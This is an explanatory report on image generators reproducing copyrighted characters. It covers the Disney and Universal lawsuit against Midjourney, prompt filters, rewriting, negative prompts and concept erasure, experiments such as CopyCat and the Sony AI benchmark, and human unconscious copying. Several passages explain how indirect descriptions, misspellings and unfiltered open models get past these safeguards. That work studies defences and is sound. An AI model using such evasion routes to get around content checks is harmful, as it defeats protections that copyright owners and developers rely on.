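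The judge was less worried about the missing prompts because the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were finalising a method for sampling them statistically. Such a sample would be far better evidence than a few dozen examples chosen by lawyers, but its value depends on what "associated" means. If the parties select prompts that name a character, they will learn how often people who ask for Yoda get him. To learn what people get when they ask only for a fight scene, the parties would have to include prompts that name no character. Midjourney may also be able to recover some of what the studios withheld, since the ruling does not stop it from searching its own records for prompts that the studios and their lawyers submitted.

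The same ruling limited what Midjourney could learn about the studios' own use of AI, mostly to pictures and videos intended for consumers. On 29 June Midjourney asked the court to review the decision. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes the company's argument that, if the studios themselves train models on other people's work, this is "powerful evidence" that their industry considers the practice fair use. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had already called Midjourney's efforts a "fishing expedition". Such evidence could embarrass the studios and might help Midjourney defend its training, but it would have little bearing on who should be held responsible when a generator produces Spider-Man without being asked to.

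### What happens if the user is the infringer

Disney and Universal mainly claim that Midjourney infringes copyright directly. If a court accepts part of the tool argument and decides that subscribers make the copies, the studios say Midjourney is still secondarily liable, meaning legally responsible for infringement by others. Their first ground is that Midjourney can control what its subscribers make and profits from it. Their second, contributory infringement, is that Midjourney knowingly helps or encourages subscribers to infringe.

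In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on the Supreme Court's March ruling for the internet provider Cox. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises its argument that a service isn't liable merely because some of its users infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that Midjourney actively encouraged anyone to do so. The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread the ruling and said it still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

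Midjourney's Explore page could matter a good deal, because the studios say the company uses it to advertise what the service can copy. Their evidence of encouragement looks weaker than in a separate lawsuit that Disney and Universal brought against the Chinese company MiniMax in September 2025. They accuse MiniMax of promoting its generator's ability to copy famous characters under the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". In 2005 the Supreme Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for actively promoting infringement, and MiniMax's slogan seems closer to that conduct than Midjourney's searchable gallery does. But the gallery isn't neutral either, because it shows visitors both Yoda and the prompt that produced him.

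If Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still argue that it infringes directly, but they would have fewer other claims to rely on if the court decided that the person typing the prompt makes the copy. The tool argument could then leave a copyright owner with claims mainly against individual users, most of whom it could never find.

On September 29, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the copy must include the captions, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. Midjourney had said in its answer that it did not know whether its data included the studios' works, and that only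 a small fraction of the pictures might contain frames from their films.

The captions may be the most useful part for the user who wanted a fight scene. The studios' experts could count how many pictures of Spider-Man are captioned with his name and how many only with "superhero". If many are captioned only with "superhero", that would help explain why a generic prompt returns him. It would also be harder to attribute his appearance to the user, since Midjourney chose the data and the user never saw it.

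Judge John Kronstadt had not yet ruled on the July motion when PayAuthors published its report in mid-October. A trial is probably some way off. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* reported in 2025 that both sides had proposed timetables running well into 2027, with about 14 days in court.

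## The view that safeguards around the model can do it well enough

Disney and Universal assume that blocking works when they complain that Midjourney could block Yoda as it already blocks nudity. OpenAI has built its image products on a similar assumption. If they are right, a generator doesn't need to understand copyright, and its developer doesn't need to train a new model on licensed pictures. The developer only needs to put enough checks around the model to make violations rare.

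Many colour photocopiers won't copy banknotes. They detect a pattern that central banks print on the notes and stop, without any understanding of counterfeiting law. An image generator could block Mario just as mechanically if some part of the system recognised him. The developer could also block another character on the day its owner complains, which is much quicker than retraining the model.

The checks don't have to be perfect either. Suppose 2 in 100 ordinary prompts produce a protected character nobody asked for, and the safeguards stop 99% of those pictures. One picture in 5,000 would then contain such a character, which is rare enough for a designer, though not for a service that makes millions of pictures a day.

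Developers may also have a legal motive for adding safeguards. According to He and colleagues, American fair use law might permit training on copyrighted pictures if developers take steps to keep close copies out of the results, but the question is far from resolved.

### One request and the checks it meets

Suppose a plumbing firm wants a picture for a leaflet and types "A cheerful plumber fixing a sink, red cap, blue overalls, photo." Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, use this prompt as an example of hinting at Mario without naming him. The firm may have chosen the cap and overalls only because they look like work clothes.

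**Blocked names.** The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of forbidden names. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, includes such lists among the model's protections. This check would block a request for Mario, but not the firm's prompt, which names nobody. A misspelt name might also pass, though the models of 2024 were less likely to draw the character from it. When He and colleagues changed one letter in the names of 50 characters, the model they tested drew only 8 of them, compared with about 30 when the names were spelt correctly.

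A language model can then rewrite the prompt. Yin and colleagues' version splits it into parts such as subject, clothing and setting, and compares each part with a collection of protected names and features. It replaces the riskiest parts, looking for substitutes that are less risky but close in meaning. The cheerful plumber becomes a smiling technician in a neutral-coloured cap and work uniform. He no longer looks like Mario, but if red and blue are the firm's colours, the picture is unsuitable for the leaflet, whereas an illustrator might have kept the colours and left out the moustache.

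Rewriting a prompt can also change too little. When He and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to rewrite the prompt "Mario" under instructions adapted from OpenAI's, one result omitted the name but still described a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. OpenAI warns that rewriting may also alter a request's meaning. In one of its examples, rewriting added two human onlookers to a scene of tiny potato kings. Such changes are easier to spot if the system returns the new prompt with the picture, as Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes for developers who use DALL·E 3 through its cloud service.

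**Negative prompts.** Writing "not Mario" in the prompt is a poor way to keep him out, because models that combine language and pictures struggle with negation, as *VSF* (2025) notes. Developers can use a separate negative prompt instead, which lists what the picture should not show. At each step of making the picture, the network estimates the noise twice, once using the ordinary prompt (the positive estimate) and once using the negative prompt. The system combines the two:

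noise estimate = negative estimate + w × (positive estimate − negative estimate)

The number w sets how strongly the prompts steer the picture. If w is 1, the negative estimate cancels out and only the positive one remains. If w is 3, the setting He and colleagues used for three of their models, the system starts at the negative estimate and moves three times the distance to the positive one, ending well past it and further from Mario. For example, if the negative estimate at some point in the picture is 4 and the positive estimate is 5, the combined estimate is 7. Where the positive and negative estimates agree, as they might about the sink, the part in brackets is zero and the negative prompt has no effect.

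*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains that image models commonly use the same formula with an empty prompt when nobody has supplied a negative one. The models therefore normally make the second estimate anyway, and putting Mario's name into it adds almost no computation.

However, a negative prompt can't do much until the unwanted object has begun to appear. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps per picture and found that a negative prompt removes an object by cancelling it out as it forms. For nouns, the effect was strongest around the fifth step. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt did not focus on the right part of the picture until step 8, when the plant was nearly complete. Applying a negative prompt only at the very start could even backfire.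 With "glasses" as the negative prompt for just the first three steps, the model drew glasses it would otherwise have left out.

Another model can check the picture before the user sees it. This catches some characters that got through because the prompt looked harmless. But a small logo in the corner is easy to miss if the system compares whole images, so Yin and colleagues compare them region by region. On pictures that people had rated for copying, their method was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the best of three older methods. On a second collection, it was right only 59.3% of the time. The method also needs a picture of the protected work, which a developer is more likely to have for Mario than for an obscure photograph.

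A safeguard can check a picture before it is finished. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that checks about halfway through generation, when the network's estimate of the final picture is already clear enough to classify. Stopping there saves about half the steps.

**Refusal.** If a check fails, the system can decline the request or try again. When a classifier caught a sexual image from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's system resubmitted the prompt and used the same classifier to steer the second image away from the problem. A developer could do the same when a plumbing firm asks for a plumber and the model draws Mario. A second attempt is much better for the firm than a refusal, especially if the system doesn't explain why it refused.

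These checks can change what people get from the same model. Marcus and Southen used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft Designer and got SpongeBob from "animated sponge" and the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO from "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie." The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* reports that the same prompts gave acceptable pictures in ChatGPT, which had more safeguards. In another conversation, though, a user asked ChatGPT for concept art of a plumber exploring pipes full of treasure and got a man who had little in common with Mario beyond a red cap. When the user then asked for the character to look into the camera, ChatGPT returned Mario.

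### The CopyCat study

A 2024 study by He and colleagues, with code published as CopyCat, measured how well prompt rewriting and negative prompts worked. The researchers tested five image models and one video model on 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon. Four of the image models and the video model were open, so the researchers could add safeguards themselves. The fifth image model, DALL·E 3, didn't accept custom negative prompts, and they used it mainly to show that detailed descriptions could produce characters despite OpenAI's own protections.

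They scored the pictures in two ways. The first score was the number of characters that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, detected. They asked it whether each picture contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers also judged a sample of 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Oddly, agreement was only 69% when the question named the character to look for.

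The second score measured how well the picture fit what the user wanted. Another model estimated the probability that the picture showed the right general kind of thing, such as a cartoon mouse. Playground v2.5, the researchers' main test model, averaged about 0.75 when the names were spelt correctly. When the researchers changed three letters in each name, the model drew only one of the 50 characters and the score fell to about 0.33.

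Without safeguards, Playground drew about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48% when it described them in around 60 words without the name. The researchers generated a hundred descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close the model's text encoder placed them to the name. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and the most distant produced 16. Five words that often appeared beside a character's name in picture captions worked almost as well as the long descriptions, and twenty such words worked better.

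The researchers then tried the safeguards on prompts containing only the character's name. Rewriting alone cut the number of characters from about 30 to 14. The best negative prompt, which combined the character's name with ten associated words, cut it only to about 21 on its own. Using both cut it to about 4, which suggests that a negative prompt works much better when the ordinary prompt no longer names the character.

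The other open models gave similar results, except the video model. The table shows averages from three runs of the 50 characters, first with no safeguards and then with rewriting and the best negative prompt.

| Model | Characters, no safeguards | Characters, both safeguards | Fit, no safeguards | Fit, both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
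| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The detector makes too many mistakes for the difference between 2 and 4 characters to mean much, but the drop from about 30 is far too large to be explained by scoring errors. VideoFusion still produced 11 of the 50 characters, possibly because the researchers examined three frames from each video, which gave each character more chances to appear.

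The safeguards also didn't seem to make the results worse for users. The fit score stayed level or rose, probably because the rewritten prompts contained more detail. But this score overstates how well the safeguards serve users, since any cartoon mouse counts as a success. The parent who wanted Mickey for a birthday card would be dissatisfied, and the plumbing firm that lost its colours might be too.

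The results in the table also apply to people who typed a character's name, most of whom presumably wanted that character. For prompts without a name, He and colleagues tested negative prompts but reported no figures for combining them with rewriting. When they put the character's name in the negative prompt, descriptions produced about 10 characters instead of 21, and five caption words produced 12 instead of about 20. So roughly half the characters still appeared for the people most likely to be surprised by them. A later study, *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), combined rewriting and negative prompts with instructions to the model.

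### What several checks achieve together

CopyCat did not test a check on the finished picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives some idea of how much such a check can add, although its tests covered rules on matters such as violence and sexual content, not copyright. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to provoke forbidden pictures, and 685 of the resulting pictures broke its rules. The check on prompts caught 77.2% of these, and the check on pictures caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1%, so 27 would have reached the user, about one for every 115 prompts.

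If the two checks had failed independently, only about 20 pictures would have got through, so the checks evidently had some blind spots in common. Stacking safeguards may therefore not reach one error in a million, because each one may not catch most of what the last one missed. If the language model that reads the prompt doesn't recognize a character, the one that inspects the picture may not either, and a fifth check with the same gap would not help.

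A low error rate can also hide many refusals. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 on 500 early-trial prompts that had seemed likely to produce public figures. With the final safeguards, only about 0.7% did, but the system refused nearly 63% of the prompts, some before it made a picture and some later. Many of the refused prompts may have asked for a celebrity, which OpenAI's rules required the system to refuse or change. The figures don't show how many asked for an invented politician or singer.

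More recent research suggests that safeguards can become less intrusive. Wang, Li and colleagues used five recent open models to compare Alibaba's system with a conventional pair of checks, one on the prompt and one on the finished picture. Counting refusals as acceptable, both approaches gave acceptable results for at least 97% of 10,000 test prompts, compared with 44% to 57% without safeguards. The conventional checks blocked 9% to 11% of the harmless requests, while Alibaba's system blocked or noticeably altered 3% to 5%. This may be partly because Alibaba's system can, instead of refusing a risky prompt, remove the part of its numerical representation associated with, say, SpongeBob and let the model draw the rest. These figures combine protected characters with pornography and gore, so they don't show how well the system handled characters alone.

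Outsiders know less about how well commercial safeguards protect copyright. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports test results in nine categories, including hate, self-harm and political content, but has none for copyright. When Hoag and colleagues ran their tests in March 2026, protected characters, faces and logos still got past the safeguards.

### Whom the safeguards protect

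A photocopier can block copies of a banknote by detecting a mark printed on it. A picture of Mario has no such mark to identify him as Nintendo's property, so a system has to be able to recognise Mario in particular.

CopyCat also tested the phrase "Copyrighted character" as a negative prompt, in place of a character's name, and found that it didn't help. With ordinary prompts, Playground still drew about 30 characters, the same as before. With rewritten prompts it drew about 17, slightly worse than the 14 it drew without any negative prompt. A generic phrase that worked would have let developers protect every character at once by adding it to all requests. It probably failed because captions tend to describe what a picture shows and seldom mention who owns it. The model can steer away from Mario or red caps, but it has learned too little about copyright to avoid other people's property in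 general.

The successful negative prompts contained the character's name, or words the researchers had chosen for their association with that name. For most of the study, He and colleagues assumed that the system could tell which character to avoid, but they also tested two ways of spotting risky prompts, using 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model flagged about 94% of the descriptions and about 3% of the ordinary prompts. Searching for similar text in a database of character descriptions did slightly worse on both counts.

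These are good results, but real users type far more harmless prompts than risky ones. Suppose again that 2 in every 100 prompts would produce a protected character. Out of 10,000 prompts, the language model would correctly flag about 187 and wrongly flag about 325, so refusing every flagged prompt would block more harmless requests than risky ones. Adding a negative prompt or checking the picture more carefully would be better, because a false alarm would then barely affect the user. The flagged descriptions were also fairly detailed, and a prompt as short as "videogame, plumber" gives a detector much less information.

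Some systems protect very few characters. Alibaba's *InGuard* was tested with a list of five: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. The researchers treated all other characters as harmless, so *InGuard* was supposed to block SpongeBob but allow his friend Patrick Star, who belongs to the same owner. Such a short list is reasonable for testing whether a system can follow a policy precisely, but it would leave out nearly every copyright owner. The prompts *InGuard* was supposed to block also named the character, unlike the plumbing firm's, and its classifier could pick only one protected character per prompt, which is a problem for a scene with both Elsa and SpongeBob.

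A large company could make a much longer list and update it daily. The list could cover the characters that models draw most readily, since those tend to be famous, and this may be enough to prevent most accidental copying. But it would probably still miss uncredited stock photographs. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was "not able to anticipate all permutations that may occur" in requests involving copyright and trade marks. A human illustrator can't list every protected character either, but she can invent her own plumber instead of copying a picture, even if she doesn't know who owns the picture.

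### Removing a character from the model

A developer can also change the model itself so that it no longer draws a certain character, which researchers call concept erasure. In one version, the developer chooses a replacement for Mario, such as an ordinary plumber, and trains the model a little further. This training adjusts the model's weights until "Mario" produces an ordinary plumber, just as "plumber" does. It takes much less computing than training a new model on images that don't include Mario.

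Erasing Mario from a model can damage other images, because the weights that help to draw his overalls also help to draw other people's. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing one concept mainly affected closely related ones and left most others intact. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold bells on church roofs. The model had drawn both poorly from the start, and they got worse whatever the researchers erased. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also examines this kind of unintended damage.

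Erasure can also remove too little. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" did not remove red cars, while erasing "red car" affected red buses. By analogy, a model with Mario erased might still draw him in a racing kart but become worse at drawing plumbers with moustaches. The study also found that erasing narrower versions of a concept one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. For a character with dozens of costumes, that would mean many rounds of training, and each round could damage something else.

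People can often recover content that a developer has erased or blocked, so neither approach is guaranteed to stop a determined user. This hardly matters to the plumbing firm, which isn't trying to get Mario. It matters more to Nintendo, particularly when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the name list, the rewriting or the check on the finished picture, because those are separate programs. Erasure changes the model's weights, so it may be the only one of these safeguards still in place.

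## Whether human artists follow these norms without being told

People who complain that a generator drew Mario for a plumbing firm usually assume a human illustrator would have known better. There is good evidence that artists know rules about copying that their clients never mention. The evidence that they follow those rules is weaker, and psychologists have found that people often copy without noticing.

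### Why a client can leave so much out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that almost all contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and some conditions are too hard to describe or check. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. Neither side would expect the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, even though the contract includes neither exception.

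Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it, even though nobody mentioned vases when she took the job. She does so because she expects that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty. Lawyers call an unwritten obligation like this an implied term. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

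An illustrator who gave a plumbing firm a picture of Mario could expect an angry client and perhaps a letter from Nintendo's lawyers. An image model's basic training includes no such penalty, so developers have to add one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can give a machine a complete list of norms, because norms vary too much with the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need. But if those people consider the vase sacred, they may believe that breaking it will hurt their chances of recovery. The machine would therefore need to predict what the people around it would condemn and give that prediction some weight when it acts.

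This conjecture dates from 2018, before chatbots could answer questions about copyright. A current language model can probably explain who owns Mario, but it could still send the image model a prompt that produces him if neither its instructions nor its training leads it to act on that knowledge.

### How artists learn the rules

Artists learn these norms partly from others. Teachers and colleagues tell them what they may copy, and they also learn from reading about lawsuits. Contracts for commissions often include a promise that the work is original, so a client who asks only for "a cheerful plumber" may already have prohibited copying in the contract. A fair comparison would therefore allow the developer to give a generator standing instructions too, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3.

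In some trades, artists police copying with little help from the law. *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (Oliar and Sprigman, 2008) examines stand-up comedians, whom copyright has never protected effectively. Comedians once treated jokes as more or less free to use and put little effort into writing new ones. Over the following half-century, they developed rules about who owns a joke, how its owner can transfer it and how to punish a thief. They enforce these rules informally, sometimes with threats or even violence. The paper reports that comedians invested much more in original material under this system, although other changes in the business may have contributed.

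Tattooists can use copyright but rarely do. *Tattoos & IP norms* (Perzanowski, 2013) draws on interviews with 14 tattooists across the United States, who described norms that Perzanowski calls nuanced, overlapping and occasionally contradictory. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, tattooists who design a piece for a particular client have fairly strict rules against copying it, while street shops work from books of standard designs, called flash, which are there for reuse. Newcomers have to learn this distinction, since two similar drawings of a rose could fall under opposite rules.

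Unwritten norms can also give permission. In *Tattoos, Norms, and Implied Licenses* (2023), Perzanowski writes that tattooists widely accept certain implied licences as part of the bargain with a client. He worries that a few copyright lawsuits will weaken this understanding and expose other tattooists to legal risk.

Fans who write stories or draw pictures about existing characters have strong norms too. Fiesler and Bruckman (2019) interviewed fan creators about their "unwritten rules" and found that they agreed closely. Some of the rules are stricter than the law. In a talk based on 33 interviews from two studies, Fiesler (2015) pointed out that fair use does not require permission, but that fans expect one another to get explicit permission before remixing a fan's work, even though many of them would never think of asking Disney.

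Fans also tend to be more careful with artists who have little money or fame. infoDOCKET's *Remixers' Understandings of Fair Use Online* (2014) summarises an earlier study by Fiesler and Bruckman, in which people thought fans were more likely to credit a smaller artist and less likely to obtain that artist's work illegally. Filters on image generators do roughly the opposite, protecting Mickey Mouse, whom fans draw freely, better than the work of an obscure illustrator.

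These studies rely heavily on what people said about their own communities. Perzanowski found some of his interviewees through others he had interviewed, so he may have missed tattooists who copy and don't care what their colleagues think. Interviews can show that artists know the rules, but they are poor evidence of how often artists break them.

Informal punishment also works best among people who know each other. In 2008 Oliar and Sprigman saw "no reason to suspect, absent more data, that the norms-system underperforms". Pham quotes that judgement in *Standing Up for Stand-Up* and notes that social media has since changed the setting. A person who reposts a joke from an anonymous account doesn't have to work alongside its author. Similarly, most people who use image generators aren't illustrators and have no reputation among illustrators to lose.

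### Copying without noticing

Someone who knows the rules can still break them by mistaking a memory for a new idea. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each student then tried to recall their own answers, and finally to think of others that nobody in the group had given.

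Students recalled another person's answer as their own, or offered an old answer as a new one, in 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The share of students who did it at least once was 75% on one measure and 70% on another, according to The Marginalian (2014). Even a 5% chance of borrowing each answer would give a person about a 71% chance of borrowing at least one in 24.

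The rate of accidental plagiarism depends on the task. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes experiments in which people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. But neither task is much like illustration. The number of well-known musical instruments is limited, so it is easier to repeat "trumpet" by accident than to redraw somebody's painting.

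Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, studied a situation closer to studio work, where people often develop one another's ideas. Groups of four suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each person then wrote down three ways to improve some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the participants tried to recall only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

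The 27 people who finished the first experiment wrongly claimed as their own an average of about 0.3 ideas they had left alone, 0.5 they had pictured and 1.4 they had improved. In an earlier study from the same research programme, improving ideas twice produced up to 13 times as many false claims. In another, the effect persisted even when people had a financial reason to avoid plagiarism. A designer who spends a week refining a colleague's sketch could therefore sincerely remember it as her own. However, improving an idea did not make people more likely to repeat it when they tried to think of something new.

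Research on design has found more direct evidence of copying in new work. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes the 1991 study by David Jansson and Steven Smith that started this research. Student designers worked alone on a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the brief. The coffee-cup brief, reproduced in CMU DRC's *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Designers who had seen an example tended to repeat its main features, even when told to avoid particular ones. Because these features made the designs worse, Jansson and Smith concluded that the designers had copied them inadvertently, and called this design fixation.

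Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, tested 94 psychology students, who had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for an imaginary planet like Earth. About half first spent 90 seconds looking at three example creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail. The percentages below are averages across the students in each group.

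| Feature | Drawings by students who saw no examples | Drawings by students who saw examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Tail | 15% | 37% |
| Four legs | 14% | 19% |

Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples changed what they drew but not how many creatures they drew. In a second experiment, a 23-minute task between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. In a third, the researchers told some students to make their creatures very different from the examples, and those students copied just as much. Students told to follow the examples drew creatures that were more similar to them, so students could apparently copy more on request but not less.

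Warnings have worked better in other research. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) cites a 2005 study in which telling people to avoid an example's faults eliminated fixation. In their own experiment, Neroni and Crilly gave 109 people word puzzles that encouraged a habit, then a puzzle with a shorter solution. Of those who had first read an explanation of fixation, 94% stuck to the long solution, about the same as the 92% who had received no warning. Only 72% did so among people who had first tried a similar number puzzle and been told whether they had become fixated. Seeing their own mistakes therefore seems to help people, at least with puzzles.

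Even experts can copy from an example without fully noticing. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested people at a workshop on how designers think, most of whom were engineering academics. The participants had 45 minutes to design a device for shelling peanuts in places without electricity. Some saw a petrol-powered example that was complex, expensive and likely to damage the nuts. They produced fewer ideas than those who saw no example, reused more of its features and only partly noticed its influence. A third group saw the example along with analogies and a list of other energy sources, which reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

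If Midjourney is right that its models learn much as people do, these results are a reason to expect the models to copy by accident sometimes. But copyright doesn't protect ideas such as a tail or a petrol engine, so reusing one is very different from drawing Mario. None of these experiments measured how often working illustrators deliver infringing pictures. Without that figure, nobody can say precisely how reliable a generator would have to be to match them.

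### George Harrison and "He's So Fine"

In the best-known legal case of unconscious copying, Bright Tunes, the publisher of the Chiffons' 1963 hit "He's So Fine", sued George Harrison over his 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". Both songs are built on the same two short musical phrases, repeated in nearly the same pattern.

In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), a federal judge in New York found that Harrison had not copied the song deliberately. The judge thought he had chosen the combination of phrases because he subconsciously remembered it working in a song he knew. That was still infringement, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1983.

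Harrison failed to recognise a song that had reached number one in the United States, so a song's fame doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. But he could describe in court how he and his fellow musicians had developed "My Sweet Lord", and the judge could compare his account with the music. The court also held him responsible for the copying, even though it accepted that he hadn't meant to copy.

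### Copying that artists accept

Artists copy openly all the time, and other artists often approve. Students learn by copying paintings in museums. Film directors restage famous scenes as a tribute, as Brian De Palma did in *The Untouchables* with the pram rolling down the steps from *Battleship Potemkin*. A parody has to resemble its target closely enough for the audience to get the joke.

Honesty about the source matters in all these cases. A student who presents her copy of a Vermeer as a study has done nothing wrong, but she would be a forger if she sold it as a Vermeer. A director paying tribute, unlike a plagiarist, hopes that viewers will recognise the original. Fans apply a similar rule to credit. The research that infoDOCKET summarises found that they consider it unnecessary when the source is obvious, so a drawing of Mario needs no note about who invented him.

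Fan art also depends on copyright owners' tolerance. The Organization for Transformative Works, a group that represents fans, told the US government that fair use protects transformative remixes. Courts decide that case by case, and some fan art probably infringes. Many owners leave non-commercial fan art alone because suing fans is expensive and unpopular. Fans often argue that their work brings the original a wider audience. An owner who has ignored fan drawings for years may still object when somebody starts selling them on mugs, and may treat a company with millions of subscribers differently from an individual fan.

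A rule that a generator must never draw Mario would be stricter than the norms artists follow. An illustrator might draw him for a nephew's birthday, refuse to put him on a plumbing firm's leaflet and hesitate over a magazine cartoon. Her view of who owns Mario could be the same in all three cases. To imitate her, a generator would need to know who wanted the picture and why.

### Where an illustrator still has an advantage

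The experiments on unconscious plagiarism don't suggest that an illustrator would often draw Mario by accident. People in those studies forgot where an idea had come from, which is much easier to do with a stranger's week-old suggestion about a brick than with a character whose name and games are widely known. Even if an illustrator started with a red cap and a moustache out of habit, she would probably notice the resemblance before she finished. She has much less of an advantage with an obscure photograph that she saw once and forgot, which she may copy as innocently as a generator's user does.

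She can also ask what the client has in mind. If the plumbing firm wants a red cap and blue overalls, she can email to find out whether those are the company's colours or whether somebody was thinking of Mario. A developer could build a generator that asks such questions, but a customer who expects a picture within seconds may find them annoying.

Once a picture is finished, the client can ask the artist where it came from. Her account may be unreliable, since even people who study design have only partly noticed how an example influenced them. Her sketches and reference photographs are better evidence. If she did copy, the client can refuse to pay, the copyright owner can sue her, and other clients can stop hiring her. An image generator can't be penalized in these ways, so any penalty has to fall on the developer or the user.

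The comparison also depends on how many pictures each makes. Suppose an illustrator makes 200 pictures a year and one in 100 takes too much from someone else's work, so that she produces two such pictures a year. A generator that was a hundred times more careful, but made ten million pictures a day, would produce about 365,000 a year, as many as 182,500 illustrators like her. But those illustrators would need a century to make as many pictures as the generator makes in a year. If its pictures replaced ones that people would otherwise have commissioned, there would be far less copying. If most of them were pictures that nobody would have paid an illustrator to make, the copying would add to what illustrators already do.

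A generator's mistakes are also less varied than human artists' mistakes. One illustrator's habits affect only her own clients, but a model that strongly associates plumbers with Mario will draw him for thousands of people. Norms that rely on owners' tolerance may fail at that scale, because an owner who ignores a few hundred fan drawings may object to several million. However, the developer can correct the association for all its customers at once, which no one can do for a whole profession of illustrators.

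## How often generators produce protected material nobody named, and why

The Sony AI benchmark, published in July 2026, is one of the broadest tests of how often image generators produce protected subjects. On average, about a third of its prompts produced a picture with a recognisable character, celebrity or logo. The share for ordinary requests is probably much lower, because most of the prompts either named a protected subject or described one closely. Nobody knows how often working illustrators deliver infringing pictures, so there is no human rate for comparison.

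### What Sony AI tested

Hoag and colleagues listed 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 38 comic-book heroes and villains, 43 cartoon and manga characters, 35 video game characters and 39 company logos. Roughly half came from North America and Europe and the rest from East and Southeast Asia. Each subject got nine prompts, making 1,809 in all. Three were direct and gave the name, either on its own or with a description. The other six were indirect: two lists of up to 50 keywords, two descriptions of about 30 words and two of about 60. A language model wrote the keywords and descriptions, and a program rejected any that included the name.

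In March 2026 the team sent the prompts to fourteen generators and asked for two pictures per prompt from each. The team ran three open models on its own computers, and companies hosted the other eleven. A separate model, the detector, then checked each picture for any character, celebrity or logo, without access to the prompt.

The refusal rate and the recognisable-IP rate are both shares of all the prompts, so a generator that refuses half of them can't have a recognisable-IP rate above 50%. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the recognisable-IP rate by the share of prompts the generator accepted.

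| Generator | Refused | Recognisable IP, all prompts | Recognisable IP, accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 48% |
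| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% | 38% |
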